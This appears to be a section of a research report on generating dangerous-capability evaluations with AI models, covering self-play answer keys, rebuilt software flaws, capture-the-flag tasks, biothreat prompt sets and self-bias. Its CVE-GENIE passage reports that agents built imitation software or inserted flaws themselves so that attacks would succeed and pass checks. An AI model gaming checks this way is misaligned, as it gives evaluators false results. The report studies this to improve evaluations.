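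This kind of search is well suited to finding faults, which helps a company that needs to know where a model fails at contract work. But an evaluator worried about an attack needs to know whether the model can succeed by any route that matters, even if it fails elsewhere. A generator told to find weaknesses will find some in nearly any model, so the resulting low score is weak evidence that the model is safe.

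Brown and colleagues also tested questions written for one target model on other models. Questions aimed at strong models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet were generally hard for weaker ones too. The exception was the forecasting questions aimed at o1-mini, which were easy for other models, perhaps because o1-mini was an unusually poor forecaster. Difficulty for weaker models is not evidence that questions will stay hard for stronger ones, which a lasting test requires.

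### Training loops and their answer keys

Some research groups train models on generated problems. One copy of a model writes problems, another learns by solving them, and the cycle repeats. These loops are informative about testing because they repeatedly reward the generator for writing difficult problems, and in some cases researchers have measured what happens to the answer keys.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of a small model and no outside problems. One copy, the challenger, writes mathematics questions. The other, the solver, answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the key. If a share $\hat{p}$ of the ten answers match the key, the challenger's reward is

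$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

less a penalty for repetitive questions. When five answers out of ten match, the reward is 1, and when nine match, it is 0.2. After training on this reward, the challenger writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which between three and seven answers match, and trains the solver on them. A key can thus rest on three matching answers out of ten.

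To see whether the questions got harder, Huang and colleagues took 200 from each round and treated GPT-4o's answers as the truth:

| Round | Score of the first-round solver | Voted keys that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 79% |
| 2 | 53% | 69% |
| 3 | 47% | 63% |

The same solver did worse on each new set, so difficulty rose, but the accuracy of the keys fell even faster. Some of this apparent decline may come from GPT-4o's own mistakes in mathematics, which are probably more common on harder questions. But a real decline has an obvious cause, since the vote is only as accurate as the solver and the challenger gets the most reward when the solver is unsure. The reward also doesn't separate hard questions from badly worded ones. If a question has two reasonable readings, the solver's answers may split evenly between them, which gives the challenger the maximum reward.

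Training with the loop improved scores for a while. The average score of a solver with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) rose from 42.6 to 49.1 on standard mathematics tests over three rounds, then dropped to 46.5 in the fourth. The smallest model declined after one round. In an interview for VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, Huang acknowledged that the falling quality of the answer keys is a fundamental problem for this approach.

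A model can still learn from a problem set in which a third of the answer keys are wrong, because the other two thirds are right, but a test with that many wrong keys is close to useless. A model that correctly solved every question in R-Zero's third set would score 63%, and an evaluator who trusted the keys would conclude that it was far from mastering them.

The same pattern appears outside mathematics. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the answer keys in VisPlay, a similar loop for questions about images, fell from 72% to 61% correct over three rounds. The paper addresses this by using a program to work out the answers. A model first describes an image as a structured list of objects, colours and positions, and a checker compares each claim with the image. Templates then turn the list into questions and compute the answers from it. This makes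 the arithmetic reliable, but an error in the list still leads to an error in the answer key.

This is easier still for programming, where running the code gives the answer. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this method to check coding tasks that one model both proposed and solved. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 46.4 on mathematics tests after this training, against 49.9 after R-Zero. R-Zero's problems were mathematical, which no doubt helped. Even so, R-Zero scored higher despite its unreliable answer keys, so its success as training is weak evidence that its questions would make a sound test.

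*Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) extended checking by program to multi-step tasks. In one setting, a simulated shop with a database of customers and orders, the generator first looks up orders and tries out the tools. It then writes a task in four parts: an instruction, a program that checks the result, an example solution and three failed attempts. The system runs the solution and the failed attempts, and keeps the task only if the checking program accepts the solution and rejects every failed attempt.

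Very few drafted tasks pass the automatic checks. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, 47.7% of drafts came with a checking program that ran. The share fell to 9.5% when the program also had to accept an example solution, and to 5.2% when it also had to reject the failed attempts. At that rate, producing the 800 tasks that the team trained on would require more than 15,000 drafts. This is affordable when a program filters the drafts, but would be prohibitively expensive if an expert had to read each one.

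One of the researchers then reviewed 50 attempts at the surviving tasks from each version of the system. Requiring an example solution had removed many impossible tasks but left a larger share of careless checking programs, because a program that accepts everything also accepts the example. Also requiring failed attempts eliminated these programs from the sample. A large share of impossible tasks remained, mostly because the instruction left something out. For example, a customer might ask to return one of her latest orders without saying which. The example solution returns a particular order and the checking program looks for that same order, so running the code can't reveal that the target has no way of knowing which one to return. Impossible tasks are the worst fault to have left in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

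Training on these tasks raised the same 8-billion-parameter model's average success rate on human-written tasks in four settings from 12.0% to 23.5%. The filter also made the model's tasks more uniform in difficulty. This did not happen when Llama 3.1 70B wrote the tasks, which suggests that better generators lose less variety to filtering.

More recent loops keep improving for longer. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the challenger a few human-written examples to imitate and filters for problems of middling difficulty. In *MM-Zero* (2026), which uses questions about images, the solver's average score rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five. These gains measure the solver's performance but not the accuracy of the answer keys, and in R-Zero the two moved in opposite directions.

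*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) deals with tasks that have no single correct answer, which makes them closer to a long laboratory plan. A third model, the judge, scores the solver's responses. A judge that never changes would eventually stop detecting improvements, so it has to be trained too, and its own verdicts are poor training data. *J-Zero* instead trains it on two kinds of pairs in which one response should be better because of how it was produced. The solver's response should beat the challenger's, because only the solver has trained to answer well. And a response that the models assemble from the solver's answers to smaller parts of a task should beat one the solver writes in a single attempt. The loop kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the rival methods declined after two, and it beat them by an average of 8.0 points on open-ended tasks.

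This method is clever. Like a planted solution, it gets its information from the way the pair was made, but it only ranks the two plans. Splitting a plan into parts will probably make it more complete, but if the solver is wrong about how a cell culture behaves, both versions will contain the error. The judge would then be correct to prefer the better plan, even though both would fail.

All the models trained in these experiments were small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters or fewer where the results above give a size. A frontier model would presumably write better questions and vote more accurately, but it would also set harder problems, and the R-Zero results don't show which effect would be larger.

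### When later models take the test

Work in mathematics came close to testing a model's questions on its successor, though nobody planned it that way. Shah and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*, wanted questions harder than those in MATH, a widely used benchmark based on school competitions. They had a model list 114 skills that MATH requires, then asked for questions that each combined two of them, such as finding an area and reasoning about prime numbers.

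The generator first confirmed that the two skills were different, then wrote a question and a brief solution. In a fresh attempt, without being told which skills were involved, it tried to solve the question while looking for reasons it couldn't be solved, such as missing information or an absurd amount of calculation. It then judged the question against seven criteria four times and took the majority verdict. It solved the question four more times, and the system discarded any question that produced four different answers. Graduate students reviewed the remaining questions, often choosing ones that models had got wrong but with many correct ideas. They changed 130 of the final 210 questions and 97 of the solutions. Some changes fixed typos, while others made impossible questions solvable or easy questions harder.

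The new set is called MATH² because models' scores on it were close to the square of their scores on MATH. The formula for linked steps predicts this for $n = 2$ if a model's chance of applying each skill correctly is roughly equal to its MATH score.

| Model | MATH | Square of the MATH score | MATH² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72% | 52% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 37% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 21% | 19% |
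| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73% | 53% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 86% | 73% | 76% |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote 116 of the 210 questions but answered only half of the full set correctly, so models can help write questions that they can't reliably answer. The students deserve much of the credit, since they chose the questions and decided the correct answers.

The last two rows show the effect of training models in long chains of reasoning. OpenAI's o1-preview, which had this training and came after GPT-4 Turbo, scored 76%. The DeepSeek model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with similar training, rose from 19% to 63%, well above the model that had written most of the questions. Both scored higher than the square of their MATH scores. Combining skills had made the questions hard for the models of early 2024, but this change in training removed much of that difficulty within about a year.

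A better model should score higher, but scores near the top of the scale are hard to interpret. o1-preview failed about 50 questions, and evaluators would need to know whether these involve mathematics beyond its reach or mistakes that the students overlooked, because questions with wrong answer keys accumulate among those that strong models fail. The total score doesn't distinguish between the two. With only about 50 failures left, the test also has little room to measure improvement in the next model.

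The other projects also include some generators that were weaker or older than their targets:

| Work | Generator | Newer or stronger target | What settled the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024), Claude 3 Opus | Wikipedia, mathematics software |
| Brown and colleagues, forecasting | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | The rules of probability |
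| Brown and colleagues, online harassment | Mixtral 8x22B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Shah and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo and others | o1-preview | Graduate students |

In every row, something other than the generator's own knowledge determined the correct answers. When Li and colleagues' generator wrote economics questions without Wikipedia, they were far too easy. The median score of the 17 models was 95%, and the generator's successor, released about three months later, answered every question correctly. The harassment row describes a different kind of test. It measures whether the target will write abusive messages, and a model doesn't need much ability to ask for one.

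The gaps in the table are also small, only a few months or one step in training method, and the subjects are ones where people could still check the answers. To find out whether a generated test would measure a much stronger model correctly, researchers would still need an independent measure of what that model can do.

Since a run of AutoBencher costs so little, evaluators could avoid saturation by building a new test for each new model, searching until the best score fell to about 60%. But if each year's model scores 60% on a different test, nobody can tell from the scores whether the newer model is more dangerous.

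## System demonstrations: generated tasks in cybersecurity and biology

AutoBencher and similar systems write questions on harmless subjects. Evaluators would like to generate test items as easily in cybersecurity and biology, but a program can check far more of them in cybersecurity than in biology.

### Packaging old hacking challenges

A program can grade a capture-the-flag challenge by checking whether a submission matches a hidden string, called the flag. A good flag is too long and arbitrary to guess, so anyone who submits it has almost certainly exploited the weakness that leads to it. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of handling flags. Some organisers fix the flag in advance and publish only its hash, a value computed from the flag that can confirm a correct submission without revealing the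 flag. Others have the system create a new flag each time it starts, so memorising an earlier flag doesn't help a model.

Zhuo and colleagues wanted hundreds of working challenges to train hacking agents. An archive maintained at Arizona State University had 658 suitable ones from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025, but each needed its computer environment rebuilt. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to do this. The model uses a challenge's files and description to determine whether the player needs a server to attack, then writes the configuration files that install the right software in a container (a sealed bundle that runs the same way on any machine). A script checks that the container builds and starts, and that its services respond on the expected network ports.

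Of the 658 challenges, 650 passed these checks in all three independent runs, and the team also tested 10% of the challenges by hand. Building a container took half a second on average, while a researcher who had tried the work manually found that it could take up to an hour per challenge.

The 98% success rate shows that the services start, but not that the challenges can be solved. A container with the wrong version of a library might respond on the right port and still be impossible to break into. Two models, given hints from published solutions for some challenges, solved 274 of the 658. If a target model fails one of the other 384, an evaluator can't tell from these checks whether the challenge is hard or broken. Zhuo and colleagues changed details such as port numbers and file locations between attempts, partly so that a configuration error by the model wouldn't spoil every attempt.

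Human authors make such mistakes too. While building the containers, the team found four errors in the original archive, where people had recorded the flags by hand.

### Rebuilding known software flaws

CTF-Dojo reuses puzzles that people designed, while other systems start from flaws in real products. The public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue lists tens of thousands of these flaws. An entry usually has a short description, the affected versions and some links, perhaps to the developers' fix. Turning an entry into a working task is slow. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) cites a project in which 43 people spent more than 3,600 hours rebuilding 368 Linux flaws, or about ten hours per flaw.

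Their own system, CVE-GENIE, divides the work among several language-model agents. One rebuilds the old version of the software, another writes an input that triggers the flaw, and a third writes a program to confirm that the input worked. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) use similar teams of agents that also write a fix.

| | SEC-bench | CVE-GENIE | CVE-Factory |
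|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws attempted | 898 | 841 | 454 |
| Working tasks | 200 (22%) | 428 (51%) | about 300 (66%) |
| Reported average per flaw | $0.87 | $2.77 | 48 minutes |

The success rates aren't comparable because the projects chose their flaws differently. Ullah and colleagues took every flaw published over 12 months with public source code. Luo and colleagues favoured recent flaws that looked easy to rebuild and avoided those that needed proprietary software or special hardware. Lee and colleagues began with 38,201 records and discarded most of them before the agents started. The dollar figures may be averages over all attempts, including failures. In that case, a working task cost roughly $4 in SEC-bench and $5.40 in CVE-GENIE, still far less than the cost of ten hours of a specialist's time.

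SEC-bench has the simplest check. It covers only programs in C and C++ and relies on a sanitizer, a tool that reports when a program uses memory it shouldn't. A task is valid if the input causes the expected report in the old version of the program and no report after the repair. The agents rebuilt the software in 82% of cases, set off the flaw in 39% of those, and produced a working repair in 69% of the remaining cases, so they completed all three steps in 22% of cases overall.

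Two of the researchers, each with more than five years in security engineering, then inspected every task. Some bug reports contained the developers' repair, which a target model could have copied, so the researchers removed it. They also compared the generated repairs with the official ones to catch any that got rid of the flaw by deleting the code around it. A script identified 17 tasks that failed when the team retested the repairs, and the team corrected these by hand. The sanitizer couldn't have found the leaked answers, because a task still runs normally when its instructions contain the solution.

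### Inserted faults, intended and otherwise

When CVE-GENIE's agents couldn't get the real software running, they sometimes built a simplified imitation of it, and some agents put a flaw into the code themselves to make the attack easier. The attack then succeeds and the checking program confirms it, so running the task doesn't reveal the cheating. Ullah and colleagues added critic agents that read the other agents' logs. When they removed the critics, only 8 of a sample of 15 flaws that the full system could rebuild came out genuine. The other seven correspond to the reported 47% rise in false successes. The critics' feedback helped the agents fix small oversights, but an agent that had built an imitation usually still had one after five rounds.

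Inserting a fault on purpose is a legitimate way to write a test, and people did it long before language models. The agents' inserted flaws were a problem because they were falsely labeled as natural flaws in real products. An evaluator would have believed that a model had exploited a natural flaw, when it had found one that another model had inserted because it was easy to exploit.

Ullah and colleagues also have reservations about inserting bugs deliberately. VulChecker, an earlier dataset with inserted bugs, covers five types of weakness in two programming languages and includes no working attacks to show that the bugs can be triggered. CVE-GENIE's tasks cover 141 types in 22 languages. A set of programs from a 2016 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, went out of date quickly because it was small and its bugs were simple. This evidence concerns older tools, and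 a current model could presumably insert subtler bugs. For now, though, the large collections of realistic tasks use bugs that programmers introduced by accident.

### How the generated tasks compare with experts' tasks

Luo and colleagues made the most direct comparison with human work. They took 215 flaws that security experts had already turned into tasks for another benchmark, PatchEval, and had CVE-Factory build its own task for each from the same starting information. They then tested each set of repairs in the other set's environments and found that 95% of the generated repairs passed the experts' tests. After excluding cases where the generated tests were clearly stricter, they found that 96% of the experts' repairs passed the generated tests.

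These are good results for the repairs and environments, but the evidence on the tests, which serve as the answer key, is less convincing. When the team ran the generated tests in the experts' unrepaired environments, only 55% worked as they should. Luo and colleagues attribute the rest to stricter security standards (16%) and to tests that needed the whole system running when the experts had rebuilt only part of it (29%). As an example of a stricter standard, one test checked Windows file paths, while the experts had covered only Unix ones. The three figures add up to 100%, which would mean that none of the 215 generated tests was wrong, and that would be surprising. Luo and colleagues also report that 74% of the generated tests were at least as thorough as the experts' tests, but a model made that comparison.

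The 66% success rate on recent flaws is better evidence, because only tasks that passed manual validation counted as successes. About a third of the attempts did not produce a usable task, even though the team had picked flaws that looked promising.

### Harder tasks, or only more of them

A rebuilt flaw is about as hard to exploit as it was in the original product. None of these systems has a step that raises the difficulty, so they mainly add more tasks, which may not help much with saturation. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) reports that David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Several hundred more challenges of the same kind would presumably have delayed them only a little.

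The rebuilt tasks can still be harder for the target model than they were for the generator, because the generator had more information. In SEC-bench, the building agents had the full bug reports and often the developers' repair, and they completed all 200 tasks in the final set. Target models received a description of the flaw, the sanitizer's report and the code. They triggered the flaw in at most 18% of the tasks, and repaired it in at most 34% when also given an input that triggered it. Part of this gap comes from selection, because tasks the builders failed were left out. The scores also date from 2025, and current models would surely do better.

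Ullah and colleagues measured how much the extra information was worth to the generator. They took the same 15 flaws and removed parts of the record:

| Information available to CVE-GENIE | Flaws rebuilt, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Everything | 15 |
| No security advisory | 11 |
| No repair | 10 |
| Short description only | 9 |

With only a short description, the system still succeeded on 9 of the 15. These were easy cases, chosen because CVE-GENIE could rebuild them reliably, so privileged information might matter more for difficult flaws. In this sample, though, the gap between the tasks the generator could set and those it could solve unaided was fairly small, and a stronger successor might close it.

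Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, tried to make existing challenges harder. Their tool, Evolve-CTF, is an ordinary program that rewrites a challenge's code without changing what the code does. It then runs the reference solution to confirm that the new version can still be solved. They chose 16 challenges that leading models could already solve reliably, made 23 variants of each, and tested nine models in 13 configurations. The share of attempts that succeeded fell as the changes piled up:

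| Change to the challenge's code | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments | 97.0% |
| Useless loops | 88.5% |
| Useless loops, conditions and functions, and irrelevant comments | 64.0% |
| All of these and new names | 55.7% |
| Scrambling with an obfuscation tool | 28.4% |

Renaming, one of the easiest ways to disguise a task, made almost no difference. Combined changes lowered the scores, but this is less useful than it looks, because the models mostly ran out of tokens while working through the clutter. The model reached its limit of 200,000 tokens in 97.9% of failed attempts, and used up its allowed submissions on wrong flags in only 1.1%. A model with a larger budget might do much better. Honarvar and colleagues say that their variants don't test any new security skill.

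Scrambled code has some relevance to a threat model, since attackers do meet software that its makers have deliberately made hard to read. But the underlying challenge may be trivial. In three of the 16 challenges, running the supplied program reveals the flag, and nearly every model solved every variant of those three, scrambled or not. Evolve-CTF may be most useful for finding challenges like these so that evaluators can discard them.

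The supply of rebuilt flaws is also uneven across types of software. CVE-GENIE rebuilt 73% of flaws in software libraries, 45% in web applications, 18% in desktop programs, two of seven in mobile software and one of 13 in blockchain and finance. A test built this way will have many flaws from libraries and hardly any from mobile software. Industrial control equipment, where an attack could do far more damage, often depends on the proprietary software and special hardware that CVE-Factory avoids.

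These tasks also differ in how close they come to an attack. In CVE-Factory, the target must repair a flaw, which is a defender's job. In SEC-bench, it must produce an input that triggers a flaw, but crashing a program is usually several steps short of taking over the machine, and even further from taking over a company network like those the UK AI Security Institute's experts build by hand.

### Skill or memory

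One weakness of recycled flaws as test material is that the answers are public, so a model may have read the repair, the security advisory and several blog posts about the flaw during training. One precaution is to use recent flaws. The flaws in CVE-GENIE's main run all appeared after the training data of its two models ended, and Luo and colleagues keep updating LiveCVEBench, a set of 190 tasks, with new flaws.

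This works only for a while, because a flaw that was new to the generator may be in its successor's training data a year later, and the successor is the model the evaluators want to test. However, they can easily generate replacement items, since the catalogue gained 7,152 new entries in December 2025 alone.

Another precaution is to keep the target model from finding the answers during the test. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) give their models a web search but filter out the flags and known write-ups. They use only challenges with a published write-up, which they need to divide the solution into steps and give partial credit. The filter can't remove what a model learned in training, so a model may have already memorised these published solutions.

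In Evolve-CTF, changing the names in the code did not reduce models' performance, which is some evidence that they had not been recognising challenges by those names. But each variant keeps the original weakness and method of attack, so a model that remembered the method would still succeed.

Training on generated tasks can also distort comparisons between models. Luo and colleagues used CVE-Factory to produce more than 1,000 training tasks and trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on successful attempts at them. Its score on LiveCVEBench rose from 5.3% to 35.8%, above that of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had no such training. Part of the gain was real skill, because the model also improved from 12.5% to 31.3% on Terminal-Bench, a general test of command-line work, but part was probably familiarity with the way CVE-Factory constructs its tasks. An evaluator who saw only the LiveCVEBench scores might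 conclude that the trained Qwen3-32B was more capable than Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Whether to discount a score that comes from memory depends on the threat model. Many organisations are slow to install patches, and a model that has memorised how to exploit last year's flaws is dangerous to them even if it cannot find new ones. If evaluators are worried about undiscovered flaws, a score that comes from memorised exploits could badly overstate the danger.

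### Biology: drafting is quick and grading is not

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts about bacterial weapons, a field where a program can't settle the answers. The prompts came from web-based prompt generation, red teaming (in which people act out an adversary's decisions) and searches of existing benchmarks. The researchers tied each prompt to a place in a hierarchy of categories, elements and tasks that describes how an attack might proceed, which keeps the prompt linked to the threat model.

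After removing duplicates, they assessed whether each candidate could reveal uplift, meaning help beyond what a person could get from ordinary tools such as a search engine. This check and general quality control left 1,010 prompts, about one in seven. The yield is lower than SEC-bench's, but the comparison is loose because some discarded prompts may have been good questions that someone else had already asked.

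None of the 1,010 prompts has an answer key. The prompts call for long, open-ended answers, and in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) write that this rules out automatic grading. They rejected multiple-choice questions as too crude a measure of the risk. Leaving out an answer key also makes the set less hazardous to hold.

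In the trial run, 15 experts graded 942 responses from one model. Some had doctoral-level training in microbiology or a related science, and others knew about biological weapons or about how terrorists and states run covert operations. Each expert rated between 200 and 400 responses for accuracy, completeness, novelty, how likely a user would be to accept the answer, and how dangerous the answer would be if made public. This produced 3,000 to 6,000 sets of ratings, or about three to six per response. If each set takes five minutes, grading one model takes 250 to 500 hours of expert time.

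Even that effort yields only judgments of written responses. The software also assigned responses to graders at random, so a microbiologist could have graded an answer about covert operations.

Other recent work in biology also relies on expert authors. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 expert-written items that test whether a model refuses hazardous requests and answers harmless ones. Items like these should be comparatively easy for a language model to generate, because grading only requires knowing whether the tested model should have answered. Someone still has to decide which requests are hazardous, though, and few people can judge that well.

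In *BioSecBench-Function*, Wang, Xu and colleagues avoid expert grading for one kind of question. They ask a model to work out biological function from real experimental data, and they describe the benchmark as verifiable. A laboratory has already run the experiments, which are the slow part. The method suits questions about interpreting results, but it can't test whether a new procedure that a model proposes would work, because nobody has yet run that experiment.

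More ordinary questions wouldn't solve the problem either. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. They found that many existing biology tasks no longer distinguished between the models, while a harder group still did, and that recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. The most useful new tasks are therefore difficult ones, whose answers the fewest people can check.

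### Where the expert hours go

Experts also worked on the cyber projects, but they mostly checked tasks. Once Lee and colleagues had corrected a SEC-bench task, a program could grade every later model on it without more work from experts. In the biothreat trial, experts graded the answers, and they would have to do so again for each new model.

Suppose a generator drafted another 7,000 biology prompts. At the same yield, about 1,000 would remain after people filtered them, and grading each model on the enlarged test would require another 3,000 to 6,000 expert ratings. The generator would save the time spent writing questions, which was probably the smaller part of the work, but it would roughly double the grading.

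Running a similar batch of cyber tasks would reveal most of the faulty ones, provided that somebody also checked for leaked answers, imitation software and challenges that start but can't be solved. Evaluators with only a few experts could reasonably have them check samples of the cyber tasks and spend most of their time on biology.

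## Controlled experiments: whether a generated test favours its author

A model may score higher on a test it wrote than its ability warrants. Two studies from 2025 measured this advantage, called self-bias, and found it in nearly every case. In the first study, most of it came from wrong answer keys. A generator makes a mistake when writing the key, repeats it when taking the test, and gains a point. A stronger successor that answers the same question correctly loses a point, which is a worse problem for an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous the successor is. Neither study tested dangerous capabilities or gave a generator's test to its successor, so applying their results to those cases requires some inference.

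### Measuring the advantage

Raw scores can't reveal self-bias, because tests differ in difficulty. A model that scores 70% on its own test and 60% on a human-written one may simply have written an easy test. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. Self-bias is the difference between this relative score on the model's own test and on a human-written one:

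$$B(M) = \frac{A_{\text{own}}(M)}{\bar{A}_{\text{own}}} - \frac{A_{\text{human}}(M)}{\bar{A}_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy of model $M$ and $\bar{A}$ is the average accuracy of the reference models. Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test and 50% on a human-written test, while the reference models average 60% and 50% on the same tests. Its relative scores are 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias is 0.10.

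The seven generators were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They wrote tests in mathematics and language understanding with BenchMaker, an earlier system by Yuan's group. In BenchMaker, a model lists attributes that a question might have, such as its topic, picks a combination and writes a question to fit. Further steps raise the difficulty and have the model correct its own work. All seven models then took every test. For comparison, the team used two human-written tests, MATH and MMLU-Pro, the second of which has hard multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

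Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The same seven models also served as the reference group, so their relative scores must average exactly 1 on any test, and the human-written test cancels out of the average self-bias. A self-bias of 0.103 therefore means that models scored on average about 10% above the group's mean on their own mathematics tests, or about six percentage points if that mean were 60%.

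This cancellation is useful because some models may have seen the human-written questions in training. Yuan and colleagues suspected this of models whose relative scores were lower on nearly all the generated tests than on the human-written ones, and a statistical check found signs of it for two models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Such exposure makes a model's own self-bias look too small and its rivals' too large, but it does not distort the average.

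### Where the advantage comes from

Yuan and colleagues measured three possible sources separately:

| Source | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | The model's answers to human-written questions became the key | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Choice of questions | A different model rephrased the generator's questions and wrote the key | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
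| Style | The model rephrased human-written questions, and the human key stayed | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

The percentages are shares of the sum of the three figures. In mathematics that sum is 0.137, a third more than the self-bias Yuan and colleagues measured directly, so the sources must overlap when they occur in the same test. The exact shares therefore don't mean much, but wrong keys were by far the largest source in both subjects.

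The "different model" in the second row was OpenAI's o3-mini, which replaced human annotators because hand-labelling so many questions was impractical. It also judged the generators' mathematics keys and accepted 87.7% on average, ranging from 82% for Qwen-Plus to 93% for QwQ-32B. These figures depend on o3-mini being right. If it tends to make the same mistakes as GPT-4o, which OpenAI also developed, it will have accepted some of GPT-4o's wrong keys. The wrong-key figures in the table are more reliable because they use questions and answers that people wrote.

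In that part of the experiment, though, the model produced its answer key by solving someone else's question. Tests with planted or program-computed answers should have much less self-bias because they avoid most of its largest source, but Yuan and colleagues did not test this.

They did prove that models must gain, on average, from writing their own keys. Suppose $T$ models answer a question, and model $i$ gives the answer $y$ with probability $p_i(y)$. Let $E_{\text{own}}$ be the average chance that a model's answer matches a key it wrote itself, and $E_{\text{all}}$ the average over every pairing of a key-writer with a test-taker. Then

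$$E_{\text{own}} - E_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{y}\left[p_i(y)-p_j(y)\right]^2 \ge 0.$$

Squares can't be negative, so on average models score at least as well on their own answer keys as on each other's, and the advantage grows as their answers differ more. Both results hold whichever answer is correct.

An individual model can still score lower on its own answer key than on another model's. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and model A picks the first 90% of the time while model B picks it 60% of the time. Model B matches its own key 52% of the time and A's key 58% of the time, because A's key is more predictable. Model A matches its own key 82% of the time, so the two models still score higher on average on their own keys than on each other's.

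### How wrong keys hide a stronger successor

Suppose a generator writes 100 items and gets 20 of the answer keys wrong. That error rate is higher than the roughly 12% in Yuan's experiment but lower than in the third round of R-Zero, where more than a third were wrong. The generator then takes its own test and correctly answers 60 of the 80 items with correct keys. On the 20 items with wrong keys, it repeats its own error 15 times and gives the right answer five times, which the grader marks as wrong.

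The successor answers 76 of the sound items correctly. It repeats the generator's error on two of the others and answers the remaining 18 correctly.

| | Generator | Successor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 80 sound items | 60 | 76 | 16 |
| Matches with the 20 wrong keys | 15 | 2 | −13 |
| Score on the test | 75 | 78 | 3 |
| Answers that are truly right | 65 | 94 | 29 |

The test measures a 29-point gap between the generator and its successor as 3 points, because it overstates the generator's ability by 10 points and understates the successor's by 16. Leaving the generator out of the comparison would remove the first error but not the second, which is the one that matters for deciding whether to release the successor.

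A perfect model would score 80 on this test. If evaluators had set the threshold for a dangerous model at 85 in advance, no model could reach it by answering correctly.

The successor would score higher if it inherited the generator's mistakes. If it repeated 15 of the generator's 20 errors and everything else stayed the same, it would score 91 but answer only 81 items correctly. Each inherited error adds a point to the score and removes a correct answer, so a rising score could come from either better answers or more inherited mistakes.

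The numbers in this example are invented, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in real data in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used one model's answers to existing multiple-choice questions as the answer key and graded other models against it. Models less accurate than the one that supplied the key scored too high, especially if they came from the same developer, and more accurate models scored too low. Because people had written the questions, the experiment isolates the effect of the key. It is the closest existing evidence on what happens when a weaker model writes the answer key for a stronger model's test.

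### When the same model also grades

Many tasks have no single correct answer, so evaluators may be tempted to have the generator grade the responses as well. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied this with translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages with relatively little training text. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written each text graded the translations from 1 to 6.

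Xu and colleagues converted the grades for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged them. If $r_O(M)$ is the average rank of model $M$ on the test that model $O$ wrote and graded, and there are $n$ models, then

$$\text{bias}(M) = r_M(M) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{O \neq M} r_O(M).$$

A negative figure means that a model ranks itself better than its rivals rank it. The average ranks were:

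| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Claude's average rank was 1.12 on its own test and 1.67 on the other two, a bias of −0.55. The biases for Gemini and GPT-4.1 were −0.26 and −0.29. These figures probably overstate how much each test favours its author. With only three models, a test that ranks its author first lowers the rank of at least one other model, which makes that model's rank on its own test look better by comparison.

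Xu and colleagues then measured the effects of writing and grading separately. To measure the effect of writing alone, they graded with MetricX-QE, a translation-scoring model unrelated to the three. To measure the effect of grading alone, they used texts that people had written.

| What the model did | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Graded the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
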